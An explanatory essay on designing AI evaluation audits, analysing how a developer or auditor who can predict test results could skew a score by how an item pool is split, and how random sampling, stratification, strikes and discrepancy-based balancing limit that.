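The table shows the four cases for the pool of 1,000 items with 637 passes. The developer divides the pool into ten parts of 100, and a hostile auditor picks one whole part. A developer that can't predict the results assigns items to parts at random, and an auditor that can't predict them picks a part at random. The last column gives the chance that the chosen part reaches the 90% pass mark, which the model should miss because it passes only 63.7% of the whole pool.

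| Who can predict the results | The split | The pick | Average reported score | Chance of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | As even as possible | Lowest part | 63% | None |
| Only the developer | Uneven | Random part | 63.7% | 70% |
| Only the auditor | Random | Lowest part | About 56.3% | Practically none |
| Neither side | Random | Random part | 63.7% | Practically none |

If neither side can predict anything, the procedure amounts to an ordinary random draw of 100 items, with its standard error of 4.6 points.

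### Only the developer can predict

An auditor that can't tell the parts apart is safest picking one at random, with the same chance for each. If the K parts have scores s₁ to s_K, the expected score is then (s₁ + … + s_K)/K, which equals the pool score when the parts are the same size. So the average over many picks stays at 63.7% no matter how the developer arranges the items.

A regulator may only care whether the score reaches a pass mark, though, and the split can change the odds of that. If the mark is 90%, the developer can put 90 passes and ten failures into each of seven parts. That leaves seven of the 637 passes for the other three parts, which score 2% or 3%. The auditor has a 0.7 probability of picking one of the seven good parts, in which case the model reaches the mark. If the 100 items were drawn individually at random, the same model would have less than a one in ten million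 chance of reaching it.

The trick works even better for a model closer to the pass mark. If the model scores 81% on the pool, its 810 passes are enough to bring nine parts up to 90%, so it would pass the evaluation nine times in ten. With a random draw, it would pass about once in a hundred.

There is a general limit on these odds. Suppose a share q of the parts reaches the mark t. Those parts contribute at least q × t to the average score, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so q × t can't exceed the pool score P. Therefore

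chance of passing ≤ P / t.

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. For the worked pool the limit is 0.637/0.9, or 70.8%, and the developer gets 70% because it can only fill whole parts. Larger parts reduce the odds but don't remove the problem. With five parts of 200 items, the developer can make three reach the 0.9 mark (60%), and with two halves of 500, it can make one do so (50%).

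*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same arithmetic in a courtroom example. A judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The investigation that wins him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works but still convicts all 60, because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent. The conviction rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, twice the share of guilty defendants. The prosecutor adds as many innocent people as the judge will tolerate, just as the developer adds ten failures to each good part.

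The prosecutor in the example can gain because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction at a certain level of belief, instead of responding in proportion to it. A pass mark creates the same kind of jump. If the auditor publishes a score and nobody applies a pass mark to it, the developer can't gain on average from an uneven split.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed safety risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. Suppose they instead let the developer split a bank of 2,000 in half and tossed a coin to choose which half to use. A model that gave safe answers to only 900 of the questions, or 45%, could then pass half the time, because the developer could put all 900 in the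 same half. When testers draw the questions one by one, as the standard prescribes, this model scores about 45% and has no realistic chance of passing.

The auditor can lower the odds by scoring two random parts. The first is a good one with probability 7/10 and the second with probability 6/9, so both reach the mark with probability

7/10 × 6/9 = 0.467.

The developer can't improve on this with a different split, even if the mark applies to the combined score of the two parts. A combined 90% requires 180 passes, and no part holds more than 100, so each part needs at least 80. There are only enough passes for seven parts to reach 80, so at most 21 of the 45 pairs can succeed. Scoring three parts and requiring 90% in each reduces the chance to 29%. Each additional part requires another 100 item runs.

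Testing on a second part can also reveal that the split was rigged. The auditor has a 47% chance of getting one good part and one bad one, with scores of 90% and about 2%. Scores on two parts of an honestly shuffled pool typically differ by about 7 points.

### Why the pick has to be unpredictable

If the developer knows that the auditor always takes the first part, it can put 100 passes there and get a score of 100%. The developer also gains if the auditor only favors one part. For example, the auditor might pick part 7 with probability 30% and each of the other nine with equal probability. The developer then fills part 7 and five others with passes and puts the remaining 37 passes into one more. This raises its expected score from 63.7%, which it would get if the auditor picked uniformly at random, to 71.8%. If the developer instead arranges the passes to maximize its chance of scoring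 at least 90%, that chance rises from 70% to 77%.

A random pick protects the average because the developer can't know which parts to favour. A person trying to choose at random may have habits the developer noticed in earlier audits, so the pick should come from a physical or computed random source that both sides trust.

### Only the auditor can predict

Now suppose that the developer deals the items out at random while a hostile auditor knows every result. Each part's score differs a little from the pool score by chance, and the auditor picks the lowest. With K parts of m items, the expected loss is about

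e_K × √[ P(1 − P)/m ],

where e_K is the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula omits the correction for a finite pool because a second effect cancels it. The correction makes each part's score vary less. But the parts also share a fixed number of passes, so when one part has more than its share the others tend to have fewer, which pushes their scores apart by almost exactly the same factor.

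For ten parts, e₁₀ is 1.54 and the square root is 4.8 points, so the loss is 7.4 points and the expected score is 56.3%. For two parts of 500, e₂ is 0.56 and the square root is 2.15 points, so the loss is 1.2 points. A simpler calculation gives the same 1.2 points. One half always scores as far below the pool score as the other scores above it, so the auditor gains the average distance from the pool score, which is about 0.8 times the standard error of 1.5 points.

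The developer's score would drop by about 4 points with five parts of 200 and by about 13 with twenty parts of 50. The drop is larger with twenty parts because the auditor has more parts to choose from and scores vary more between smaller parts.

Losses this large can decide whether a model passes. When the pool is split into ten parts, a model with a pool score of 65% would score below 58% on average and would miss a 60% pass mark about seven times in ten. The developer could object but would struggle to support the objection, because the auditor followed the rules and an honest draw of 100 items can also come out 7 points low.

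Swapping the roles doesn't help the uninformed side. Suppose the model passes 950 of the 1,000 items in a pool. An informed auditor divides the pool into ten parts of 100, and the developer has to pick one at random. If the auditor puts 11 of the 50 failures into each of four parts, the model scores 89% on those parts and so misses the 90% mark four times in ten. With the failures split equally, it would score 95% on every part.

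### How much the developer can know

A developer that divides the pool has to hold the items, so it can run its model on them. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) puts the average cost of running a coding agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, which a developer with a release at stake would hardly notice.

A model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Given the run-to-run variation that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen-Plus, an item that the model passed once would be passed again about 91% of the time, so a part made entirely of such items would average barely above 90%. A developer planning an uneven split would therefore run the pool several times and fill its good parts with items that the model passes every time.

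### How much the auditor can know

An auditor that doesn't run the model on the whole pool has to predict the results. Other models' results on the same items are a better guide than the difficulty ratings that Shan and colleagues got from a language model.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call a table of such results a *response matrix*. Each row is an AI system, each column is an item, and each cell records how that system did on that item. Their examples include matrices for SWE-bench (134 systems by 500 problems) and for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU (48 models by 12,257 questions).

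*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, turns the matrix into predictions. In its simplest form, every model has an ability θ and every item a difficulty β, and

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. More complex versions also estimate how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones, or give each model several abilities instead of one.

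In the simple version, the same items are easiest for every model. An auditor can therefore pick the worst part without testing the audited model, by using other models' results to see which parts contain the hardest items. The method fails to the extent that different items are hard for the audited model.

Researchers often measure such predictions by their *AUC*, the probability that a passed item has a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Ge and colleagues tested an extended form of item response theory on coding agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. When a model and a scaffold had each appeared in the data but never together, the AUC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal. Predicting that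 an agent would solve each task as often as other agents did gave 0.85 and 0.84, so most of the accuracy came from differences in difficulty between tasks.

Predictions are much worse for tasks that no agent has attempted. Ge and colleagues used the problem statement, the reference solution and the tests to reach an AUC of 0.76 to 0.84 on held-out tasks from four benchmarks, and at most 0.70 and 0.74 on two benchmarks that they had held out entirely. Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because they mix agents of different strength. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.66 to 0.73, though it would not help an auditor sort the tasks for a single model.

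*PredictaBoard* (2025) tested whether predictors could tell when a particular language model would answer a question correctly. Most did about as well as chance, and the best reached an AUC of about 0.7. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) estimates difficulty with a trained model to avoid collecting many results for each new question. According to the paper, poor representations of the text can make the estimates wrong.

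An auditor whose item predictions correlate at r with the actual results can expect to gain about r × 7.4 points by picking the part with the lowest predicted score from ten random parts. If the predictions for passed and failed items follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a gain of about 2.5 points, 0.85 to 4.3 points and 0.93 to 5.2 points. An auditor with good public data on a pool could therefore get more than half the advantage of perfect knowledge without running the model.

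Good predictions of total scores give an auditor little help if the parts are drawn at random. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 items. Their method used a new model's answers to only 16 chosen items to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 points. If a developer made each part a separate subject, an auditor could use such predictions to find the model's weak subjects. But the predictions are too coarse to rank random parts, whose scores typically lie within 5 points of the pool score.

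### Predictions fail for the strongest models

Many methods for shortening benchmarks rely on the same response matrices, so their errors indicate how well past results predict new models' scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used the results of 30 models to choose 10% of a benchmark's items and predict other models' full scores from those items. The typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the plain average of a random 10%. The error was also 1.9 points for a family of models that had contributed no data.

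The method broke down for stronger models. When Bowyer and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the top 30%, its error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the random sample. A method based partly on item response theory had an error of 4.3 points, which was better but still worse than the random sample. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had found the same weakness in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, which compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Few beat a simple average when the new models were stronger than those in the data.

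Both papers measure predictions of total scores, whereas an auditor choosing among parts only needs to know which items are relatively hard. The failure probably still carries over, because if every earlier model failed an item, the response matrix contains no information about whether a stronger model will pass it. In an audit of a new frontier model on a private pool, the developer can run the model while the auditor may have little more than the text of the questions, so the realistic case is that only the developer can predict the scores.

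An auditor in this position shouldn't use weak predictions to choose a part, because the developer can anticipate them. Suppose the auditor plans to pick the part with the lowest predicted score, and the developer can calculate the same predictions. From the items its model passes, the developer takes the 100 with the lowest predicted scores and makes them one part. It spreads the remaining items over the other nine parts so that each has a higher predicted score. The auditor then picks the part made of passed items and reports a score of 100%. If the auditor picked at random, the expected score would still be 63.7%.

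### When a developer has a reason to split evenly

Picking a part at random protects the average score but gives the developer no reason to split the pool evenly. A developer whose model would pass with an even split will choose one anyway, because an uneven split could only lower its chance of passing. But if the model would fail with an even split, an uneven one offers its only chance of passing, so the developer has a reason to split unevenly unless the auditor might be able to tell the parts apart.

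Even the threat of an informed auditor works only if the developer has something to lose. A developer that cares about nothing except passing may as well gamble, because a score of 2% and a score of 63% are both failures. One that also cares about its published score has to weigh the two. Suppose that passing is worth as much to it as 20 extra points of score, and that the auditor is informed with probability q. The uneven split gains 0.7 × 20 = 14 points when the auditor picks at random. It costs about 61 points when an informed auditor picks one of the worst parts, since the score is then 2% instead of 63%. The gamble pays only if

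14 × (1 − q) > 61 × q,

which means that q is below about 19%.

At these values, the auditor could run the model on the whole pool in only one audit out of five, picking the lowest-scoring part in those audits and a random part in the rest. The developer must be unable to tell which kind of audit it faces when it splits the pool. This would take 280 item runs per audit on average, compared with 1,000 if the auditor ran the whole pool every time.

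## Should the auditor pick one large part, or one item from each of many small groups?

An uneven split works because a single pick decides all 100 items. Suppose the developer instead divides the 1,000 items into 100 groups of ten, and the auditor picks one item from each group. The evaluation set still has 100 items, but there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sets instead of ten. Using small groups protects the score if the auditor picks at random, but it gives far more power to a hostile auditor who can predict the results.

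### Random picks

Statisticians call this method *stratified sampling*. A pollster might sort voters by region and interview some from each, so that every region is represented. The pollster wants groups whose members resemble each other, because that makes the poll more precise. But in an AI test, the developer forms the groups and may want the score to be as unreliable as possible.

There is a limit to how unreliable the developer can make it. Let p_g be the share of items in group g that the model passes. A random pick from that group has variance p_g(1 − p_g). With n groups of equal size and a separate draw in each, the variance of the score is

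[ p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ) ] / n² = [ P(1 − P) − V ] / n,

where P is the pool score and V is the variance of the shares p₁ to pₙ. Since V can't be negative, no grouping can push the standard deviation above √[P(1 − P)/n], the value for independent random draws. For the worked pool, that is 4.8 points.

The developer comes closest to this maximum by putting six or seven passes in every group. If it instead separates passes from failures, it gets 63 groups of only passes, 36 of only failures, and one with seven passes and three failures. The score is then 64% with probability 0.7 and 63% otherwise. Separating them therefore makes the test almost exact when the auditor draws from every group, although it ruins the test when the auditor picks a whole part.

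In the worked pool, the developer can raise the standard error to at most 4.8 points, slightly above the 4.6 points for an ordinary random draw of 100 items from the whole pool. Researchers face the same issue in experiments when they sort subjects into similar groups, or blocks, before assigning treatments at random. *Insights on Variance Estimation for Blocked and Matched Pairs Designs* (2017) found that blocking never reduces precision if researchers sample each block separately and treat the same proportion of each, however badly the blocks separate the subjects. Pashley (2020), in *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, explains that blocking can reduce precision under other sampling assumptions, but the loss is usually small and the possible gain large.

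The groups also remove most of the developer's chance of a lucky pass. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to rise above its expected value:

chance of exceeding the expected score by t or more ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Reaching 90% from a pool score of 63.7% requires a gain of t = 0.263. With 100 groups, the upper bound on the chance of this is about one in a million, and the true chance is at most about two in a billion. An uneven split into whole parts reaches 90% seven times in ten.

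If the pass mark is just above the pool score, the developer can still often pass by luck. With a mark of 65%, it can divide the items so that nine of ten parts reach the mark, which gives it a 90% chance of passing when the auditor picks one whole part. If the auditor picks one item from each small group instead, the developer's best chance is about 44%, roughly the same as with an ordinary random sample.

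The auditor must make a separate draw for each group. If it draws one number from one to ten and takes the item in that position from every group, it is choosing among ten whole parts. A developer that controls the order within the groups can then put the items its model passes in the same positions in every group and recreate the uneven split.

The smallest possible groups are *matched pairs*. The developer sorts the pool into pairs, and the auditor tosses a coin to choose one item from each. Only pairs that contain one pass and one failure add randomness to the score. If D of the 500 pairs in the worked pool are of this kind, the score's standard deviation is √D/1,000. The developer can create at most 363 such pairs, one for each item the model fails. The standard deviation is then 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for a random half of the pool.

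Pairs would also fix the weakness in the example based on the Chinese safety standard. If the developer had to split the 2,000 questions into 1,000 pairs, it could reach 90% only by putting the 900 questions the model answers safely in separate pairs and then winning all 900 coin tosses.

An auditor could instead skip randomness and pick the set of items that best matches the pool. *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* (2019) describes the argument against this, which is that an experimenter who has to convince a sceptical audience should randomise at least in part, even though one who only has to satisfy himself would choose the most balanced arrangement.

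### Picks by someone who can predict the results

If a hostile auditor knows all the results, it picks a failure from every group that contains one. A developer that also knows them protects itself by making the groups as uniform as possible, with 63 containing only passes. The score is then 63%, the same as with whole parts. If the auditor forms the groups and the developer picks, the auditor also makes them uniform, and the score is 64%. Whoever divides the pool should therefore spread passes equally across whole parts, but separate passes from failures as far as possible when forming small groups.

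The two designs give very different scores when the developer can't predict the results and forms the groups at random. With small groups, the auditor finds a failure in every group except those where all ten items pass. The chance of ten passes is about 0.637¹⁰, or 1.1%, so the model scores about 1%. With large parts, it would score about 56%, because the auditor has to accept all 100 items in a part together.

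Even weak predictions let an auditor lower the score substantially. If predicted scores again follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor with an AUC of 0.7 can lower the average score from 63.7% to about 37% by picking the item with the lowest predicted score from each random group. The loss was about 2.5 points when the auditor picked a whole part. With an AUC of 0.85, picking one item from each group lowers the score to about 16%.

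A hostile auditor could hide this by cheating in only a few groups. If it picks failures in ten groups and draws at random from the other 90, the expected score falls by about six points, which could easily happen by chance. Small groups therefore protect the developer only if the developer can verify that the draws were random.

Letting the developer pick is just as dangerous for the auditor. If an uninformed auditor forms random groups of ten items, an informed developer can pick an item its model passes from almost every group and score almost 100%, because the chance that the model fails all ten is about one in 25,000. If the developer had to pick one of ten large random parts instead, the best part would give it a score of only about 71%. The developer is usually better informed than the auditor, so an auditor should never let it choose from small groups.

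When only the developer can predict the results, the auditor should generally draw one item at random from each of many small groups. If a hostile auditor may be able to predict them and nobody can verify its draws, the developer is safer if the auditor has to pick whole parts, because having only a few choices limits how much it can exploit its predictions.

### Designs in between

A compromise is to divide the pool into several blocks and each block into ten bundles. The auditor then picks one bundle from every block. Using one block is the same as picking one of ten large parts, and using 100 blocks is the same as picking one item from each of 100 small groups. The evaluation set has 100 items in every case. If the auditor picks at random, an uneven arrangement can produce a standard deviation of at most √[P(1 − P)/b], where b is the number of blocks.

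| Blocks | Items in each bundle | Largest standard deviation if the auditor picks at random | Average score if only a hostile auditor can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 48.1 points | 56% |
| 5 | 20 | 21.5 points | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | 15.2 points | 40% |
| 20 | 5 | 10.8 points | 30% |
| 50 | 2 | 6.8 points | 12% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 points | 1% |

None of the designs in between protects well against both problems. With ten blocks, for instance, a hostile auditor can lower the score by about 24 points, and the developer can make the score more than three times as variable as it would be with an ordinary random sample. It is better to establish that the draws are random and then use small groups than to look for a safe middle size.

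### Removing items in turn

Both sides could also take part in the choice by *striking*, or removing, options they dislike. In *alternating strikes*, they take turns removing one option until only one remains. Some arbitration agencies use this method to choose an arbitrator. If the two sides have exactly opposite preferences and both know the options well, each removes the other's favourites and the middle option remains.

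This works badly for single items that the model either passes or fails. Suppose both sides are informed and strike from random groups of ten. The side that starts gets five of the nine strikes. If the auditor starts, a pass survives only in groups with at least six passes, and the model scores about 72%. If the developer starts, five passes are enough, and the model scores about 89%. Both scores are well above the pool score of 63.7% because the more common result usually survives. For the same reason, a weak model scores below its pool score. One that passes 40% of the pool would score about 17% if the auditor starts and 37% if the developer starts.

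Models of jury selection predict a similar effect from *peremptory strikes*, which lawyers in the United States use to remove a limited number of potential jurors. *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts* (Ford 2010) finds that strikes shift juries towards the majority view of the population because they favour jurors near the middle, and that the shift grows when lawyers know more about the jurors. *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection* (Flanagan 2015) shows that the two most common rules for strikes make it more likely that every juror comes from the same end of the ideological spectrum.

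*Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2024) compares letting lawyers see all the potential jurors before striking any with presenting the jurors one at a time. Showing them all first removes extreme jurors more effectively but leaves fewer members of minorities on the jury. In an AI test, the minority could be a rare kind of failure that the auditor most wants to measure.

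Striking works much better with whole parts than with single items, because a part's score can take many values. If the items are split at random into ten parts and both sides know the results, the fifth- or sixth-best part survives. Its score would typically be about one point from the pool score, compared with 4.6 points for a random draw.

People don't always find the middle option, even in simple cases. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2012), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, tested four procedures on 304 students, who chose in pairs among five options worth between nothing and a dollar. When the two students' preferences were exactly opposed, they missed the middle option 16% of the time with alternating strikes. They missed it 18% of the time with *shortlisting*, where one side names just over half the options and the other picks from those, and 27% of the time with *veto-rank*, the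 common arbitration method where both sides strike and rank names at the same time.

Veto-rank worked better with practice. In a later version of the paper, de Clippel and colleagues report that it failed to select the middle option 41% of the time when students faced opposed preferences at the start of a session and 11% when they faced them at the end. Developers and auditors who used a procedure repeatedly might also improve, but both players in the experiment knew each other's full preferences, and an auditor may not know the developer's.

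### When only one side knows what to strike

If only one side is informed, striking favours that side. If an informed auditor strikes first from ten random parts and the developer strikes at random, the auditor can lower the expected score by about five points. That is less than the 7.4 points it could take off by picking a part freely, but more than the developer would lose in a random draw.

The same imbalance appears in disputes between American investors and their brokers. FINRA, the industry's regulator, draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some and ranks the rest. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied roughly 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than consumer-friendly ones. Being friendly to the industry shouldn't affect an arbitrator's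 chance of selection if both sides know the arbitrators equally well. Firms' advantage grew with their experience and shrank when the investor hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

Egan and colleagues then used a model of the system to estimate that investors, who receive 53% of the amount they claim on average, would receive 61% if arbitrators were assigned at random. About 60% of the difference comes from the firms' better strikes, and the rest comes from arbitrators lowering their awards so that firms won't strike them. Test items can't adapt in this way, though a company that sells items to developers might.

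Giving both sides more strikes makes the imbalance worse. In the model, the average award falls by six points when each side can strike six of ten names instead of four. If investors were as well informed as firms, extra strikes would bring awards closer to the middle.

Evidence from juries also suggests that the effect of strikes depends on what each side knows. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) examined 277 civil trials and found that both sides' strikes were related to jurors' race but offset each other, so the overall makeup of juries did not change. *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge* argues that strikes probably make juries more conservative, because lawyers can identify liberal jurors more easily from their demographics. Similarly, if failures were easier to predict than passes, a developer could remove the items it disliked more accurately than the auditor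 could.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025), in *Down to the Last Strike*, argue for giving both sides more strikes, which they suggest could make verdicts depend less on luck. They studied criminal trials in a Florida county and compared defendants who used all their strikes with similar defendants who stopped one short of the limit. They treat running out of strikes as a sign that chance had produced an unfavourable set of potential jurors. Defendants who ran out were more likely to be convicted, and among Black defendants the difference was about 19 percentage points.

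Their suggestion doesn't contradict the arbitration results, because lawyers on both sides of a criminal trial can question the jurors, while most investors know little about the arbitrators. An auditor that can't run the model on the pool is more like the investor, so it would do better to draw at random than to trade strikes with a developer that can.

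## In what respects can the chosen part be representative?

Two parts can have the same score and still test different things. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items in the worked pool concern biological weapons, and the model passes half of them. The developer can put all 40 in one part, fill the rest of that part with items on other subjects, and still give every part 63 or 64 passes. An auditor who then picks a part at random has a 90% chance of running a test with no questions on biological weapons, compared with about 1.4% for an ordinary random draw of 100 items.

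Language and difficulty raise the same problem. To balance one attribute, the divider can sort the items by it and deal them into the parts in turn. To balance several, it could first group the items by every combination of values, as in stratified sampling, but the combinations soon outnumber the items. Four attributes with ten values each have 10,000 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 items would leave at least 9,000 of them empty. *Discrepancy theory*, a branch of combinatorics, studies how well a split can balance many attributes at once without matching items on every one.

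### Balancing many labels

Call each value of an attribute a *label*, so that an item might carry the labels "chemistry", "French" and "hard". To split the pool into two halves, give each item i a sign εᵢ, which is +1 for the first half and −1 for the second. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if item i carries label j and 0 if it doesn't. The *imbalance* of label j is

|ε₁a₁ⱼ + ε₂a₂ⱼ + … + ε_N a_Nⱼ|,

the difference between the numbers of items with that label in the two halves.

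Even in a small pool, it can be impossible to divide every label equally between the two halves. Suppose a pool has four items and we track only the labels "French", "chemistry" and "hard". The first item is French and chemistry, the second is chemistry and hard, the third is hard and French, and the fourth has none of these labels. Any split into halves puts two of the first three items together. Those two share a label that no other item has, so the other half has no items with that label.

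József Beck and Tibor Fiala proved in 1981 that if no item carries more than t labels, the items can be split so that no label's imbalance exceeds 2t − 1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of items or different labels. In the example t is 2, so the theorem guarantees a split with no imbalance greater than 3.

Their proof also gives a method. Every item starts at 0, undecided, and slides towards +1 or −1. Each step begins with a list of the labels that more than t undecided items carry. Each undecided item carries at most t labels, so the list must be shorter than the number of undecided items. With fewer constraints than variables, the undecided items can always slide in a way that leaves the total of every listed label unchanged. They slide until at least one reaches +1 or −1, and the next step begins with a new list. A label drops off the list once at most t of its items are undecided.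 Its total is still zero then, and each of those items can shift it by less than 2, so its final imbalance is a whole number below 2t.

Suppose the 1,000 items have four attributes with ten values each, and each of the forty labels applies to 100 items. Giving every item the same fifth label keeps the halves close in size. With t = 5, the limit on imbalance is 9, and since every label applies to an even number of items, the imbalance can't exceed 8. None of the forty labels then splits worse than 54 to 46. In a random split into equal halves, a given label typically has an imbalance of 9 or 10, but the worst of the forty usually splits about 61 to 39.

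The guarantee is much weaker for small parts. Halving the pool three times gives eight parts of about 125 items, and each label should appear 12.5 times in each part. The theorem only ensures that the count is within about 8 of that number, whereas the count in a random part is typically off by about 3.

Joel Spencer proved in 1985 that n items with n labels can always be split so that no imbalance exceeds 6√n, however many of the labels each item has. For 1,000 items and 1,000 labels, this limit is 190, but a standard probability argument shows that some sequence of coin tosses keeps all 1,000 imbalances below 124. Spencer's limit grows more slowly with n, but it becomes the smaller of the two only above about 33 million items, so it doesn't help with a pool of the size an auditor would use.

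### New results in 2025 and 2026

Beck and Fiala conjectured that a constant times √t could replace 2t − 1. *Decoupling via Affine Spectral-Independence* (2025) proved this for cases where t is large compared with the logarithm of the number of items. In September 2026, Guo, Fang and Lu's *Vector Balancing via Directional Total Variation* proved it for every t, showing that some split always keeps every imbalance below 3√(2πt), or about 7.5√t. An AI system called the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent discovered the proof.

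They obtained this from a more general result, the Komlós conjecture, which also covers numerical attributes, such as an item's length or estimated difficulty. If the squares of each item's attribute values add up to at most 1, some split keeps the imbalance of every attribute below a fixed constant, however many items and attributes there are. Dividing every label by √t puts a labelled pool in this form.

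*Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) lowered the constant from about 7.52 to 6.9013. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, a review of the month of papers that followed the first proof, reports that it can't fall below 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Hollom also presents a counterexample to a stronger version of the conjecture, in which items arrive in a fixed order and the halves have to be balanced after every new item. No constant is enough in that case, so a benchmark that grows month by month doesn't have the same guarantee at every stage.

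For an audit with a few labels per item, the 1981 limit of 2t − 1 is still the better one, because it is smaller than 6.9013√t until t reaches 13. The new limits also guarantee only that a good split exists, and the methods for finding one have larger constants. The first efficient algorithm, in *Vector Balancing in Polynomial Time* (Guo, Fang and Lu, 2026), guarantees a constant of 8,272. Anand and Chen (2026), in *The Komlós Problem in Matrix-Multiplication Time*, give a much faster one with a constant below 99, and Akbas and Sra reach 37.54. Even that constant improves on the 1981 limit only when items carry more than 350 labels each. Akbas and Sra acknowledge that their algorithm's steps are far too small for practical use. They add a routine that tries a few random splits and returns one only if a calculation confirms that it is balanced, and an auditor could use the same method.

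### Balanced labels and uneven scores

A single sample can match the pool's mix of topics and still contain only passes, as in the earlier example with ten topics of 100 items. The same can happen when the whole pool is split into parts. If the model passes 63 or 64 items in each topic, a developer that knows the results can give every part exactly ten items from each topic and still make six parts that contain only passes. Balancing the labels restricts the developer only in categories where the model passes too few items to fill a part's share.

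With two halves, the restriction is stronger. Suppose the pool has 500 easy items, of which the model passes 450, and 500 hard ones, of which it passes 187. Each half must contain 250 of each kind. The most uneven split then puts 250 easy passes and all 187 hard passes in one half, which scores 87.4%, while the other scores 40%. Without the rule, the two scores could be 100% and 27.4%. The better the recorded attributes predict which items the model passes, the less the developer can skew the split. An auditor who wants balance to limit the developer should therefore record how other models did on each item, even though predictions based on those results are least reliable for the strongest new models.

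### Randomising for a sceptical audience

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to balance or to randomise. William Gosset, who published as Student, argued in 1938 that randomising can only make the groups in an experiment less comparable than they would be in the most balanced arrangement. Ronald Fisher had already proposed a compromise, which was to rule out the worst imbalances and leave the rest to chance.

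*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) attributes experimenters' preference for randomising to their need for robustness. In the paper's model, an experimenter weighs how well he expects a design to perform against how well it is guaranteed to perform if his beliefs are wrong. Randomising is best when the sample is large and robustness matters enough to him.

An AI audit has to convince people with conflicting suspicions. A regulator may suspect the developer of packing one half with easy items, while a customer may suspect the auditor of packing the other with hard ones. For any fixed split of the pool in the worked example, however well balanced its labels, some pattern of 637 passes would give one half a score of 100% and the other 27.4%, and nobody can rule that pattern out from the labels. With a random split, the expected score of each half equals the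 pool score for every pattern, so people don't have to agree on what the items have in common.

*Rerandomisation* combines the two aims by drawing several random splits and keeping a well-balanced one. Banerjee and colleagues find that this weakens the robust guarantee only very slowly as the number of draws grows. They also find that a fixed quantile of balance, such as the best of twenty draws, is a safer target than an absolute level. An absolute target can be so strict that only a few splits meet it, and a developer might then work out which items would end up together. The two sides would have to fix the number of draws beforehand and judge balance by the labels alone, since keeping the draw with the best score would restore the advantage of private attempts.

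The Gram–Schmidt walk design, by Christopher Harshaw, Fredrik Sävje, Daniel Spielman and Peng Zhang, makes randomness part of the balancing. As in Beck and Fiala's method, every item starts at 0 and moves towards +1 or −1. The algorithm picks an undecided item at random and calculates how the other undecided items should move with it so that the attribute totals change as little as possible. It then moves them all either forwards or backwards until an item reaches +1 or −1. It chooses the direction with a weighted coin toss whose odds make the expected movement zero, so every item has an even chance of landing in either half.

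A setting φ between 0 and 1 controls the trade-off. At φ = 1 each item's half depends on its own coin toss, and lower values put more weight on balance. *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* proves that the mean squared error is at most 1/φ times that of independent coin tosses. This bound applies to an AI test if the auditor estimates the pass rate by doubling the number of passes in the chosen half and dividing by the size of the pool. At φ = 0.8 the mean squared error is at most 25% higher, so the typical error is at most about 12% larger. In the pool with forty labels, the same setting reduces the typical imbalance of a label from 10 to 5 or less.

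The limit on the error holds for any set of attributes and any pattern of passes. Even a developer that deliberately mislabels items can't push the error above the limit, as long as it can't predict or influence the coin tosses. This makes the design safer than letting the developer search for a balanced split, because a large pool has a huge number of splits that balance the attributes, and the developer could choose the one that divides the passes most unevenly.

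### Representative rankings

When the aim is to compare models, a small test should also preserve the ranking that the full test would give. Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) define this in *Metritocracy* using ideas from social choice, the theory of voting. They treat each benchmark in a large collection as a voter that ranks the models, and ask which small set of benchmarks can represent the whole collection.

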